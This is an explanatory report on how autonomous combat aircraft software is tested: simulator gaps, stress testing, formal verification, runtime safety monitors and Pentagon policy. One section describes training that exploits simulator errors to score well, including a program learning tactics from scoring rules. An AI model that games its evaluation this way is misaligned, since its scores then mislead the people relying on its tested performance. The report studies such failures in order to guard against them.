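**Aerodynamics.** A program trained on one aircraft can do much worse in another that flies differently. Sun and Tan used BVR Sim to train a program only on a simulated F-16, then had it fly four other fighters. The program chose the heading, height and speed, and a separate flight controller moved the control surfaces. With a controller tuned to each aircraft, the program won 45.5% of its fights in the unfamiliar types, compared with 52.8% in the F-16. When every aircraft used the F-16's controller, it won only 13.2% in the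 unfamiliar types, and its win rate in the F-22 fell to zero, from 80% with the tuned controller.

An F-22 differs from an F-16 far more than a real aircraft should differ from a good model of itself, so these figures exaggerate the usual problem. The experiment also simulated both aircraft and used the same rule-based opponent in every fight. But it gives some support to separating flight autonomy from mission autonomy, because the tactics kept working after a change of aircraft when the flight software could handle it and mostly failed otherwise.

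A simulator can also make flying look easier by supplying exact values that a real aircraft has to estimate. Dantas and colleagues trained networks to copy a pilot's controls from 30 simulator recordings of an attack on a ground target. The best network accounted for 97% of the variation in the pilot's commands when the inputs included calculated speeds, turn rates and accelerations, but only 67% when they were limited to quantities that instruments report directly. A simpler network without memory dropped from 73% to 32%. Networks with memory lost less, probably because they could work out some of the motion from successive readings.

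**Missiles and delays.** A single modelling choice can change how the software learns to respond to a threat. In a test of BVR Sim, a missile fired from about 30 km at an F-16 flying straight took 36 seconds to arrive at Mach 1.35 under one guidance method, and 28 seconds to arrive at Mach 1.71 under another. This was a single case, but software trained against the slower missile could wait too long before turning away. A jet flying at 250 metres per second covers 2 km in the eight-second difference. Simulating delays incorrectly can cause trouble even without an enemy, as with the small drone that flew smoothly in its simulator but oscillated in the air.

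**Opponents.** Engineers can measure a real aircraft's turn rate or delay and correct the simulator, but they can't do the same for an enemy's wartime tactics. Dantas and colleagues warn that if simulated opponents don't adapt, the software may learn tactics that work only against a predictable enemy.

### How training favours the simulator's mistakes

Training tends to make these errors worse, because the algorithm keeps whatever scores well, whether through a sound tactic or a mistake in the simulator. If a simulated missile always loses its target when the aircraft makes a certain odd turn, training will probably produce software that makes that turn.

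Even small random errors have this effect. Suppose an algorithm compares 1,000 tactics, each of which would win half its real fights. The simulator's estimate of each tactic's win rate is typically off by 5 percentage points, in either direction. The tactic that looks best will appear to win about 66% of its fights, but its real win rate will be 50%.

In practice some tactics are better than others, so the search has some value. If real win rates also varied by 5 points around 50%, the tactic the search selected would appear to win about 73% of its fights but would actually win about 61%. It would still be a good choice, with about half the advantage it appeared to have.

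Running more fights in the same simulator doesn't reveal the simulator's own errors, because they affect every fight. To find them, engineers have to try the software in a different simulator or in the air. A second simulator is useful only if its builders made different simplifications. If both simulators leave out weather, for example, both will miss faults that weather causes.

PHANG-MAN, the AlphaDogfight runner-up, learned its head-on attacks from the simulator's scoring rules. Its team knew the rules and could see how they shaped its tactics, but an error deep in a radar or missile model would be much harder to notice.

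### Training in many different conditions

The usual remedy is to vary the simulator during training, a method called domain randomisation. Before each simulated fight, the computer picks new values for uncertain quantities such as weight, drag, sensor noise and delay. Training then searches for a policy π with the highest average score,

average over ξ of J(π, ξ),

where ξ is the set of values for one fight and J is the policy's expected score with those values. A trick that works at only one exact value of drag scores poorly on average, so the software is less likely to learn it.

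BVR Sim's results suggest that training on several types of aircraft helps. When Sun and Tan trained a program on five types instead of one, and used the right flight controllers, its average win rate across the five rose from 47% to 55%. Its win rate in the F-16 rose from 53% to 66%, although it had spent less of its training in that aircraft. The gain is tentative because the comparison doesn't include repeated training runs, whose results can vary by chance. The varied training also didn't make up for the wrong controller, as the program won less than 1% of its fights in both the F/A-18 and the F-22 when it used the F-16's controller.

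Engineers also have to choose the right training ranges. If each of twenty independent uncertain quantities has a 95% chance of falling within its range, the chance that all twenty do is 36%. Raising that to 95% would require each range to have a 99.7% chance of containing the real value. A value slightly outside its range may do no harm, but one far outside can. The small interceptor in the 2026 study had trained with varied delays, yet its camera lost the target for far longer than any of those delays.

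Very wide ranges can also cause problems, because software prepared for a much heavier aircraft and much slower controls may turn too gently in the aircraft it actually flies. Artificial variety can also make performance worse. When Dantas and colleagues added computer-generated flights to the pilot recordings, every network with full flight data got worse. The simplest network fell from 73% to 40% with 150 added flights, though the same network improved when it had limited flight data.

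Flights of real jets provide better evidence that engineers can manage the gap. When the X-62A behaved differently from its simulator, the team could measure how the jet flew and correct its models. Engineers can vary a simulated enemy's tactics or have the software fight copies of itself, but only within what the simulator allows. In AsaGym, for example, neither method would produce an enemy that escapes by diving.

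## What do testers do instead of testing everything?

Testers choose the most informative flights, search for failures in simulation, prove some properties mathematically and fit the aircraft with monitors that override dangerous commands. Two Department of Defense guidebooks from 2025 describe American practice. The February guidebook concentrates on machine learning, because it classes hand-written rules as "just software" that testers can check by standard methods. The September guidebook covers whole autonomous systems. Both recommend combining methods, since each misses failures that another can find.

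### Designed experiments

Suppose testers want to know how jamming, cloud and a target's height affect the distance at which an aircraft detects it. They could start from easy conditions and change one factor at a time. Eight flights would allow two in the easy conditions and two for each change. If single flights typically vary by 5 km, the estimated effect of jamming will typically be wrong by 5 km too, because it is based on only two flights with jamming and two in the easy conditions.

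Each of the three factors has two settings, and the eight flights in a designed experiment cover all eight combinations. Every flight then helps to measure every factor. Testers can compare the four flights with jamming to the four without it, and the typical error falls to about 3.5 km. Changing one factor at a time would take 16 flights to reach the same error.

The designed experiment can also show that two factors do more harm together than separately. Jamming might shorten detection range by 5 km in clear air but by 30 km in cloud, where the infrared sensor can't compensate for the jammed radar. Testers who always return to clear air before switching on the jammer would miss the larger loss.

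With more factors, testers fly only a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations. One standard design uses 24 flights to look for large effects among twenty factors with two settings each, but testers can't cleanly separate the effect of one factor from the joint effects of others. Covering arrays instead ensure that every combination of settings for any small group of factors occurs at least once.

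The September guidebook applies the same idea in stages. Testers begin with large batches of cheap simulations of one component, such as a target detector and its camera, then move on to larger assemblies and finally the whole aircraft. The early results show where the software nearly always succeeds or fails. The Department of Defense advises testers to save expensive flights for conditions where the outcome is uncertain, because a test with a predictable outcome adds little evidence. When a flight contradicts the simulations, the cause is usually a flaw in the model, so engineers fix it and rerun the simulations.

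Testers can run far fewer tests if they search for the boundary between success and failure. Suppose the software always escapes a missile fired from 64 km away and never escapes one fired at point-blank range. Testers can locate the boundary to within 1 km in six simulated shots by testing the midpoint of the remaining interval each time, whereas shots spaced 1 km apart would require 63.

This works only if there is a single boundary. A learned program might escape at 20 km, fail at 19 km and escape again at 18 km, and the search could easily miss the failure at 19 km. If chance affects the outcome, testers also have to repeat each shot several times.

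### Adaptive stress testing

Random simulation seldom produces a failure that needs a long series of particular events. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use reinforcement learning to find such failures faster. Their algorithm controls whatever the simulator would normally leave to chance, such as sensor errors, wind or another pilot's actions. It tries to make the system fail through the most likely sequence of events. If the events have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the sequence scores

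log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ,

with a penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failure with the highest score is the most likely one. A near-collision that needs a one-in-a-hundred late response and a one-in-ten gust has a probability of one in a thousand. It scores far better than one that needs ten separate one-in-ten sensor errors.

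The algorithm builds a tree of possible sequences. It spends most of its runs on branches that have scored well, but also tries some it has rarely explored, in case they turn out better. It doesn't need access to the tested software's code. Even if the simulator hides its internal state, the algorithm can work by choosing the numbers that start the simulator's random-number generator.

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS, which had worked well but would give too many unnecessary alerts in busier skies. The researchers simulated encounters between two and three aircraft and searched for near mid-air collisions. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines these as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically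 and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

The team reported its findings to the ACAS X developers, who could study likely failures before the system entered service. ACAS X later became the international standard. The method's use on ACAS X is good evidence that it can help with real safety equipment, but a search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters in which only ACAS X failed. Testers could do the same with two versions of a CCA's mission software to find what an update had made worse, without sorting through cases that both versions lose.

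Testers learn little about the total failure rate from the most likely failure. A million different failure sequences, each with a probability of one in a billion, add up to a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure. A search that reports only the most likely one makes the system look far safer than it is.

Air combat poses a more basic problem, because the method needs a probability for each event. Engineers can measure how often airline pilots respond late to a warning, but not how often an enemy will choose a particular trick, especially since the enemy may choose it precisely because it is unusual. Testers can instead train a simulated enemy to beat the aircraft. The September guidebook recommends this adversarial testing but warns that testers' assumptions about the enemy may be wrong.

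### Formal verification

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a range, including inputs that no tester would think of. The best-known proofs about neural networks in aviation concern ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft. Its original decision tables filled more than 2 gigabytes, so engineers trained 45 small networks to reproduce them in less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and both aircraft's speeds, and scores five possible instructions: turn gently left, sharply left, gently right or sharply right, or do nothing.

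In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, then at Stanford University, published Reluplex, a program that could prove statements about these networks. They used it to prove, for most of the networks, that if another aircraft is ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed, the network never advises doing nothing. They also found inputs for which some networks broke a desired rule.

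Each network contains 300 units that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. If we know which units are passing their input on, the rest of the network is simple arithmetic that a standard algorithm can check. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking nearly all of them by working out which units can't switch within the given range of inputs and splitting the problem into cases only where it has to.

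Faster tools calculate limits on each unit's output instead of exact values. These limits can be too loose to be useful. Suppose two units always have the same output, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a tool that treats the units separately calculates limits of −1 and 1. Tools that track how the units are related give tighter limits but take longer.

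By 2023, verification tools could prove some statements about an image-recognition network with about 138 million parameters, roughly 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. But those statements were very narrow, such as that tiny changes to a few pixels of one picture would not change the label the network assigned it, while the ACAS Xu proofs covered wide ranges of distances, angles and speeds. Size alone is a poor guide to what engineers can verify, because a broad statement about a small network may be harder to prove than a narrow one about a huge network.

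A proof about the network is also useful only if the network's inputs are accurate. If the radar has lost track of an approaching aircraft, a proof about how the network responds to an aircraft ahead offers no protection. Lee and colleagues add that engineers who verify whole systems often have to simplify the model or examine only part of it.

### Runtime assurance

Engineers can also let complex software fly the aircraft with a simpler program that can override it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual design. A monitor tracks the aircraft's motion, and a switching rule transfers control to a trusted backup controller when the aircraft gets too close to a safety limit. The backup then flies a simple manoeuvre that engineers have already checked thoroughly.

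The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. The monitor therefore has to check at every moment whether the backup could still save the aircraft if it took over immediately.

An aircraft descending towards flat ground at a rate v, with an upward acceleration a, loses v²/(2a) of height while levelling off. If it is descending at 150 m/s and can accelerate upwards at 40 m/s², it loses about 281 m. This acceleration requires a pull-up of about 5 g, because gravity cancels 1 g of the lift.

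A delay of half a second before the pull-up begins costs another 75 m, so the monitor must act by 356 m. The general rule is to take over when

h ≤ v²/(2a) + vt + m,

where h is the height, t the delay and m a margin for errors. At a descent rate of 300 m/s, levelling off alone takes 1,125 m, four times as much, because the speed enters as a square.

The rule works the same way whether a neural network, a set of written rules or an unconscious pilot has put the aircraft into the dive. Engineers can therefore replace the mission software without verifying the monitor again. This is a large advantage for the CCA programme, which has three competing suppliers. The September guidebook also recommends isolating safety-critical code so that less important changes need less testing.

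Engineers must decide when the backup should return control. If it does so the moment the danger passes, the mission software may dive again, and control can switch rapidly back and forth. Some systems avoid abrupt switching by changing the mission software's command as little as possible. In the example, such a system would limit the descent to 108 m/s at a height of 200 m. This is smoother but takes more calculation than a single fixed manoeuvre.

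### The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System

The most successful runtime assurance system on fighters is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor radioed him to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

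The system uses GPS and a stored digital map to compare the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain, as the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* explains. It continually calculates the path the F-16 would follow if it rolled level and made a 5 g pull-up. If that path would come within a safety margin of the terrain, the system takes control and returns it once the aircraft is clear.

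Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. The system must not activate during landing or refuelling, for example, and the pilot can interrupt it or switch it off. Hobbs and colleagues say this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot thought that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

The designers used a 1995 study to decide how late the system should act. Pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the example above, 1.5 seconds at 150 m/s is 225 m, so the system should begin recovery between 581 and 356 m.

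Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system, a software update, with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because it was written earlier. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying into the ground. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of those deaths, which would be nearly three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths.

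The 98% figure comes from a developer. To confirm it, the Air Force would have to count both the saves and the crashes that the system should have prevented but didn't. Still, other users evidently find the record convincing. The F-35 has had the system since 2019. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will fit it to two more types of jet. Israel will soon fit it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

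A related system prevents collisions between aircraft, which matters for CCA flying in formation. It considers nine manoeuvres instead of the ground system's one. Weber describes a combined version that covers both kinds of collision.

### How a monitor reduces the testing needed

Suppose the mission software would fly a CCA into the ground once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor fails to prevent this 2% of the time. The aircraft then hits the ground once in 50,000 hours. Testers would need to fly the complete aircraft for about 150,000 hours without a crash to establish that rate with 95% confidence.

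They can do it much faster by testing the two parts separately. About 3,000 hours without a dangerous dive would show that the mission software causes one less than once in 1,000 hours. 149 recoveries without a failure would show that the monitor fails less than 2% of the time. Testers can provoke those recoveries safely by giving the monitor an imaginary ground a few thousand feet above the real one. At ten dives per flight, they would need 15 flights. With 95% confidence in each part, they can be at least 90% confident in both.

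This calculation assumes that the monitor is no more likely to fail when the mission software does. A navigation fault could break that assumption by sending the aircraft too low and giving the monitor the wrong height. The Department of Defense says a validated monitor reduces the evidence needed to certify the rest of the software. Hobbs and colleagues agree that a monitor makes safety easier to establish, but they still want some confidence in the software it supervises.

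The protection also depends on how accurately the monitor models the aircraft. If the wings produce 10% less lift than the model predicts, the upward acceleration in the example falls from 40 to 35 m/s², and levelling off takes 321 m instead of 281 m. If the margin is less than 40 m, the aircraft hits the ground even though the monitor followed its rule exactly.

The autopilot fault behind the YFQ-42A crash was an error of this kind. A ground-collision monitor might not have helped, because its pull-up command would probably have gone through the same autopilot. Such a monitor depends on a flight-control system that engineers trust, which a new aircraft may not yet have.

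Sensor faults can make a rescue dangerous too. If the navigation system reports that an upright aircraft is upside down, the backup could roll it over and pull it towards the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks the systems it depends on and doesn't activate when one has failed. An enemy might be able to disable this protection by jamming GPS, unless the aircraft has another accurate source of position.

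### Why a monitor can't confirm the target

Height is easy to monitor because the aircraft can measure it accurately, the limit is clear and climbing is nearly always safe. A rule such as "fire only at enemy aircraft" is just as easy to state, but the monitor can't identify the target independently because it relies on the same radar tracks, identification replies and data links as the mission software.

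If those sources make a friendly jet look hostile, the monitor will approve the shot. A monitor that checked for a friendly identification signal would not have saved the RAF Tornado in 2003, because its transponder had failed. A monitor with an independent sensor could catch more mistakes, but that sensor would need as much testing as the identification software.

No manoeuvre is safe in every case, either. Holding fire protects a friendly aircraft, but it may let an enemy shoot first. Doing so is easier to accept for a CCA than for a crewed jet, because a CCA has nobody aboard, but it is much harder to accept if the unidentified aircraft may be about to bomb an airbase.

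A monitor can still enforce some useful rules about weapons. It can block a shot outside an assigned area, at a track that the sensors haven't updated for several seconds, or without a valid order from the operator. These rules would prevent some wrong shots without requiring the monitor to identify the target. They would also block some correct ones, especially under jamming, when tracks go out of date quickly.

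Researchers are extending monitors beyond immediate safety. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes one that checks whether a command would still let a vehicle reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A CCA could use a similar check on fuel. If it has 800 kg left, needs 600 kg to get home and burns 20 kg a minute, it can stay for another ten minutes. This check, too, works because the aircraft can measure its fuel, but it has no instrument that can measure whether a contact is hostile.

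### Widening the permitted conditions

Air forces qualify human pilots for one task at a time. The September guidebook recommends the same for autonomous systems and calls it task-based certification. A CCA might first receive permission to patrol in clear weather, then to intercept aircraft that don't resist, and later to operate under jamming. Officials withhold permission for any task without enough evidence to support it.

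Testers can also move the software gradually from cheap aircraft to expensive ones. The guidebook suggests starting with simulated physics and small drones, then moving to a fighter such as the X-62A, and only then to the final aircraft. The X-62A team expanded its dogfight tests in similar steps.

The number of trials grows with the number of stages. Testers need 59 successful trials to rule out a failure rate above 5% at one stage, so ten stages require 590 trials, or about 175 flights at the X-62A's rate of tests per flight. They can run fewer trials by also using difficult ones as evidence for easier tasks, but they may have to repeat part of the sequence for a new version of the software.

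These permissions protect the aircraft only while somebody can tell whether the conditions still apply. Software can easily check height and location, but it may not recognise a new kind of jamming, which could look like an empty sky. An enemy can therefore push the aircraft outside its tested conditions without the operator noticing.

### Human authorisation

A person may have information that the software lacks. For example, they may know that a friendly patrol is due to return along the route where an unidentified aircraft has appeared. This is the best argument for having a person approve each shot, as the Air Force promises for its CCA.

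If two aircraft are closing at 1,500 mph, they get about 3.4 km closer during the five seconds a person takes to approve a request. If one person supervises four CCA and all four request approval at once, the last one waits 20 seconds at five seconds each. By then its opponent is 13.4 km closer, more than 40% of a starting distance of 20 miles, and a missile could already have arrived.

The operator can save time by approving a target early or by setting limits in advance, such as an area in which the CCA may attack a particular track. The approval is then based on older information. If the tracker swaps the identities of two aircraft after the approval, the CCA may attack a friendly aircraft instead of the enemy the operator approved. Evasive manoeuvres don't need approval, so the CCA can still protect itself while it waits.

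More time helps an operator check the software's label only if the operator has another source of information, such as a separate radar picture or a voice link to other crews.

### Monitoring in service

Some faults are too rare for any test programme to find. The Department of Defense acknowledges this and recommends that testing continue after the aircraft enter service, with continuous monitoring, realistic exercises and teams that try to make the system fail.

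A large fleet finds rare faults quickly. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 flight hours, four test aircraft flying 500 hours a year each would encounter it about once in five years. A fleet of 500 flying at the same rate would encounter it about once every two weeks. But the squadrons would be flying with a fault that nobody knew about when the aircraft entered service.

Engineers can look for warning signs before an aircraft crashes. Auto GCAS records every activation, and a CCA could do the same for all its monitors. Engineers would then have a warning if a software update doubled the number of times the backup had to take over.

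Mistaken identities are harder to detect, because in peacetime nothing happens when the software wrongly labels an airliner as hostile. But the organisers of an exercise know who every participant is, so engineers can later compare the software's labels with the real identities. This would give the Air Force a reliable error rate for friendly aircraft in exercise conditions, but much less information about enemy aircraft and jammers, which don't take part.

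### The safety case

A safety case combines the results of all these methods, such as proofs, estimated failure rates, simulations and flight logs, into one written argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. The September guidebook uses the broader term assurance case, which can also cover security and reliability. Engineers start with a main claim and divide it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

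For the claim that a CCA won't fly into the ground, the smaller claims might be these:

- The monitor receives the correct height, according to navigation tests and checks of the terrain map.
- The monitor's code follows the switching rule, according to a formal proof.
- The pull-up begins within half a second, according to timing measurements on the aircraft's own computer.
- The aircraft can accelerate upwards at 40 m/s² at every permitted weight and speed, according to flight tests.

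If engineers are 95% sure of each claim, they can be at least 80% sure that all four are true. Confidence shrinks as an argument gets longer, even when every part looks strong. In practice the percentages are often judgements, and the guidebook warns that overall confidence is hard to assess.

Engineers also have to list reasons the argument might fail, such as GPS jamming. To address jamming, they need either evidence that the aircraft keeps an accurate position without GPS, or a limit on where it may fly low. A similar argument that the CCA won't shoot at a friendly aircraft would depend on its ability to identify aircraft under jamming, where the evidence is weakest.

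A safety case can give false confidence if the people writing it already assume the aircraft is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found it full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. A competent safety case would probably have exposed the danger. The same mistake with a CCA would be to treat a long list of successful demonstrations as proof of safety and look for objections only afterwards.

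| Method | Failures it addresses | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Designed experiments | performance that drops as conditions get harder | sudden failures between test points |
| Adaptive stress testing | rare sequences of events | events that the simulator leaves out |
| Formal verification | violations of a precisely stated rule | wrong inputs from the sensors |
| Runtime assurance | collisions and other measurable dangers | attacks on the wrong target |
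| Staged expansion | use in conditions nobody has tested | changes that nobody notices |
| Human authorisation | wrong shots that a person can recognise | errors in the picture the person sees |
| Monitoring in service | faults too rare for the test programme | faults that appear only in war |
| Safety case | gaps in the combined evidence | false assumptions that everyone shares |

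## How much testing is enough before these aircraft enter service?

No US rule sets how many flights or simulated fights an autonomous combat aircraft must complete before it enters service. Officials judge whether the evidence is good enough when they order the aircraft, again when they send it to a squadron, and again when they allow it to fight. Evidence that justifies starting production may be far too weak to justify sending the aircraft into combat.

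### Who decides, and by what rule

For the largest weapon programmes, US law allows only low-rate production until the weapon has finished its initial operational test. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, then reports to Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Low-rate production can still add up to many aircraft. Lockheed Martin had already delivered nearly 1,000 F-35s when the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

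Weapons that act partly on their own also come under Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that the revision added a decision flowchart and a working group but no major new limits on development. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it qualifies for an exemption or a waiver. A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous and doesn't need this review.

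The Air Force calls its CCA semi-autonomous and promises that a person will decide on every weapon release. As described, the aircraft don't need the senior review in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, but they still have to meet its testing rules. Under the 2023 text, developers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. After the initial operational test, engineers must repeat safety tests whenever they change the software, and test any new mode of operation.

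These rules cover opponents that fight back and software that keeps changing, two large gaps in the public evidence about CCA. But the directive also calls for weapons that are "sufficiently robust" without giving a number. If an official set a limit of one mislabeled contact in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 correct labels in a row to show with 95% confidence that the software meets it. Until someone sets such a limit, two honest testers can disagree about whether the same results mean the aircraft has passed.

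The directive also requires less human control than officials sometimes suggest. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official cites it for the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop". Before the 2023 revision, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the directive contained no such requirement. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase it doesn't define clearly. The Air Force's promise about CCA is therefore stricter than the rule, and later Air Force leaders could drop that promise and seek approval for an autonomous mode.

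A separate manual from December 2024 covers operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It may change soon, because DOT&E wrote in March 2026 that it would "reexamine and overhaul" its test policy, guidance and manuals.

Britain puts more weight on one person's responsibility. The Military Aviation Authority, a regulator that the government set up in 2010 after the Nimrod inquiry, requires a named senior officer to answer for the risk to life from each type of aircraft. That officer must be satisfied that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The rule doesn't set a number of flights either. The rule mainly concerns accidents, so an aircraft could satisfy it and still fight badly.

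### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, so the 2023 rules may no longer be current.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, objected to the pace. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that compressed testing or curtailed human judgement. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that countries hosting US forces might close their bases if an American weapon killed their civilians or shot down one of their jets. An enemy would then have a reason to trick a hastily fielded system into making such a mistake, even if the United States lost no aircraft.

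Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 revision, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. They surely do, since their own people suffer when a weapon misidentifies its target. But the Army wanted a reliable Patriot too, and it still took the system to war in 2003 with a classification fault that operational tests had already found.

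CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommended that the update to the directive widen the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons, wherever it runs. This could matter for CCA if a program on the ground assigned targets to the aircraft in a formation and each aircraft only carried out its instructions. The aircraft might look semi-autonomous while the program made the decisions that the directive is meant to control.

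Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly the Pentagon applies the existing rules. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review. Congress addresses notification of waivers of those rules in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the review and its test criteria into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft that would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and require DOT&E to make sure that the weapons work against adaptive opponents. Liang reported in the summer that it was uncertain whether the draft would pass Congress, and that the Pentagon's budget request would cut DOT&E's funding by two-thirds.

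### The production decision of June 2026

On 17 June 2026, the Air Force ordered both CCA designs into production, four months ahead of schedule according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Air Force awards contracts for CCA Increment 1 aircraft*. The Air Force said it did so because both aircraft already met rigorous mission requirements and were ready for full-scale manufacturing (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*).

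Much of the most relevant flying came after the decision:

| Before the decision | After the decision |
|---|---|
| first flights of both designs (August and October 2025) | first missile firing, by a YFQ-44A at a digital target (July 2026) |
| first flights with outside suppliers' mission software (February 2026) | first CCA under an F-22 pilot's direction in flight (October 2026) |
| start of weapons integration testing (February 2026) | formation flight with long-range tactics (October 2026) |
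| Experimental Operations Unit sorties at Edwards (April 2026) | first missile launch by a YFQ-42A (reported December 2026) |
| crash of a YFQ-42A and return to flight (April and May 2026) | choice of the main mission software supplier (due by summer 2027) |

The U.S. Air Force announced the weapons integration phase on 25 February, so some work on missiles had begun by June, but the aircraft had not yet fired one.

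The evidence available in June was enough to judge that the airframes flew well and that factories could build them, but it gave very little basis for judging how a CCA would fight. Airforce Technology quotes Air Force Secretary Troy Meink calling mission autonomy "the cornerstone of the CCA concept", and the Air Force ordered the aircraft about a year before it expected to choose the main supplier of the mission autonomy software.

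There is a good case for this order of events. A factory takes a long time to prepare, and engineers can load new software into an aircraft after it is built. Shephard Media's *June drone digest* (2026) reports that the first production FQ-44s will support further testing, which should produce evidence faster. At 500 flight hours a year each, twenty aircraft would log 30,000 hours in three years. The contracts cover engineering development as well as production, so the Air Force evidently expects to keep changing the design.

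The bigger risk is a fault that software can't correct. If tests in 2028 showed that a CCA needed another infrared sensor to keep track of an opponent, the Air Force would have to refit every aircraft it had built. Shephard Media reports an estimate of $4.5 billion for the first 150 aircraft, or about $30 million each. A refit costing $2 million per aircraft would add $300 million, or about 7%. It would also take aircraft away from their squadrons. A small, cheap airframe may not even have room for the sensor.

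### A smaller test office

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff from about 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He said that an internal review had found redundant functions and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

The introduction to the office's March 2026 report gives no staff numbers. In it, Carroll Quade, who was performing the director's duties, writes that testing complex weapons takes a "tremendous amount" of up-to-date expertise. He calls for more training and closer partnerships with universities, national laboratories and industry. He seems to be describing what the office needs more than assuring readers that it already has the expertise.

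DOT&E also plans to rely more on data from manufacturers, developmental tests and early use by the armed forces. It wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between kinds of testing. This can save many flights, because operational testers don't have to measure a radar's range again if the manufacturer has already done it properly. But a manufacturer has reasons to present its results favorably, and Lockheed Martin's count of X-62A intercepts left out any failures. An independent tester would need the records of every attempt and enough time to review them.

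If the three competing CCA suppliers each delivered a new software version every six months for both aircraft, testers would have 12 new combinations of software and aircraft to examine each year. A smaller office could probably manage if it concentrated on the riskiest changes and had good automatic records. It would have much more trouble if it also had to build those records, learn how the new software works and argue with three companies about missing data.

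### The case for early use

Programme leaders want operators to use the aircraft early because operators notice problems that engineers miss. An engineer who flies one aircraft at a time won't discover, for example, that a fighter pilot can't cope when four CCA request approval at once. The Experimental Operations Unit can discover this before the Air Force settles its procedures. DOT&E considers such problems important enough to measure workload, fatigue and frustration, and notes that surveys are often the only way to measure them.

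*Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, likewise recommends placing operators with developers early in a programme, when changes cost least. It also recommends that developers consider early whether operators can understand what the software is doing. Pilots may distrust a learned tactic they have to rely on, even if it works well in tests.

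Like any short programme, early use mostly finds common faults. It also can't find a weakness that only a particular enemy jammer exposes, unless somebody brings a realistic copy of that jammer to the exercise. Early exercises therefore justify changing the design sooner, but they don't justify skipping the later tests.

The other argument for speed is that delay leaves the armed forces weaker. General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, said in June that delivering CCA faster helps deter adversaries and, if necessary, defeat them. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia learns from every autonomous attack in Ukraine.

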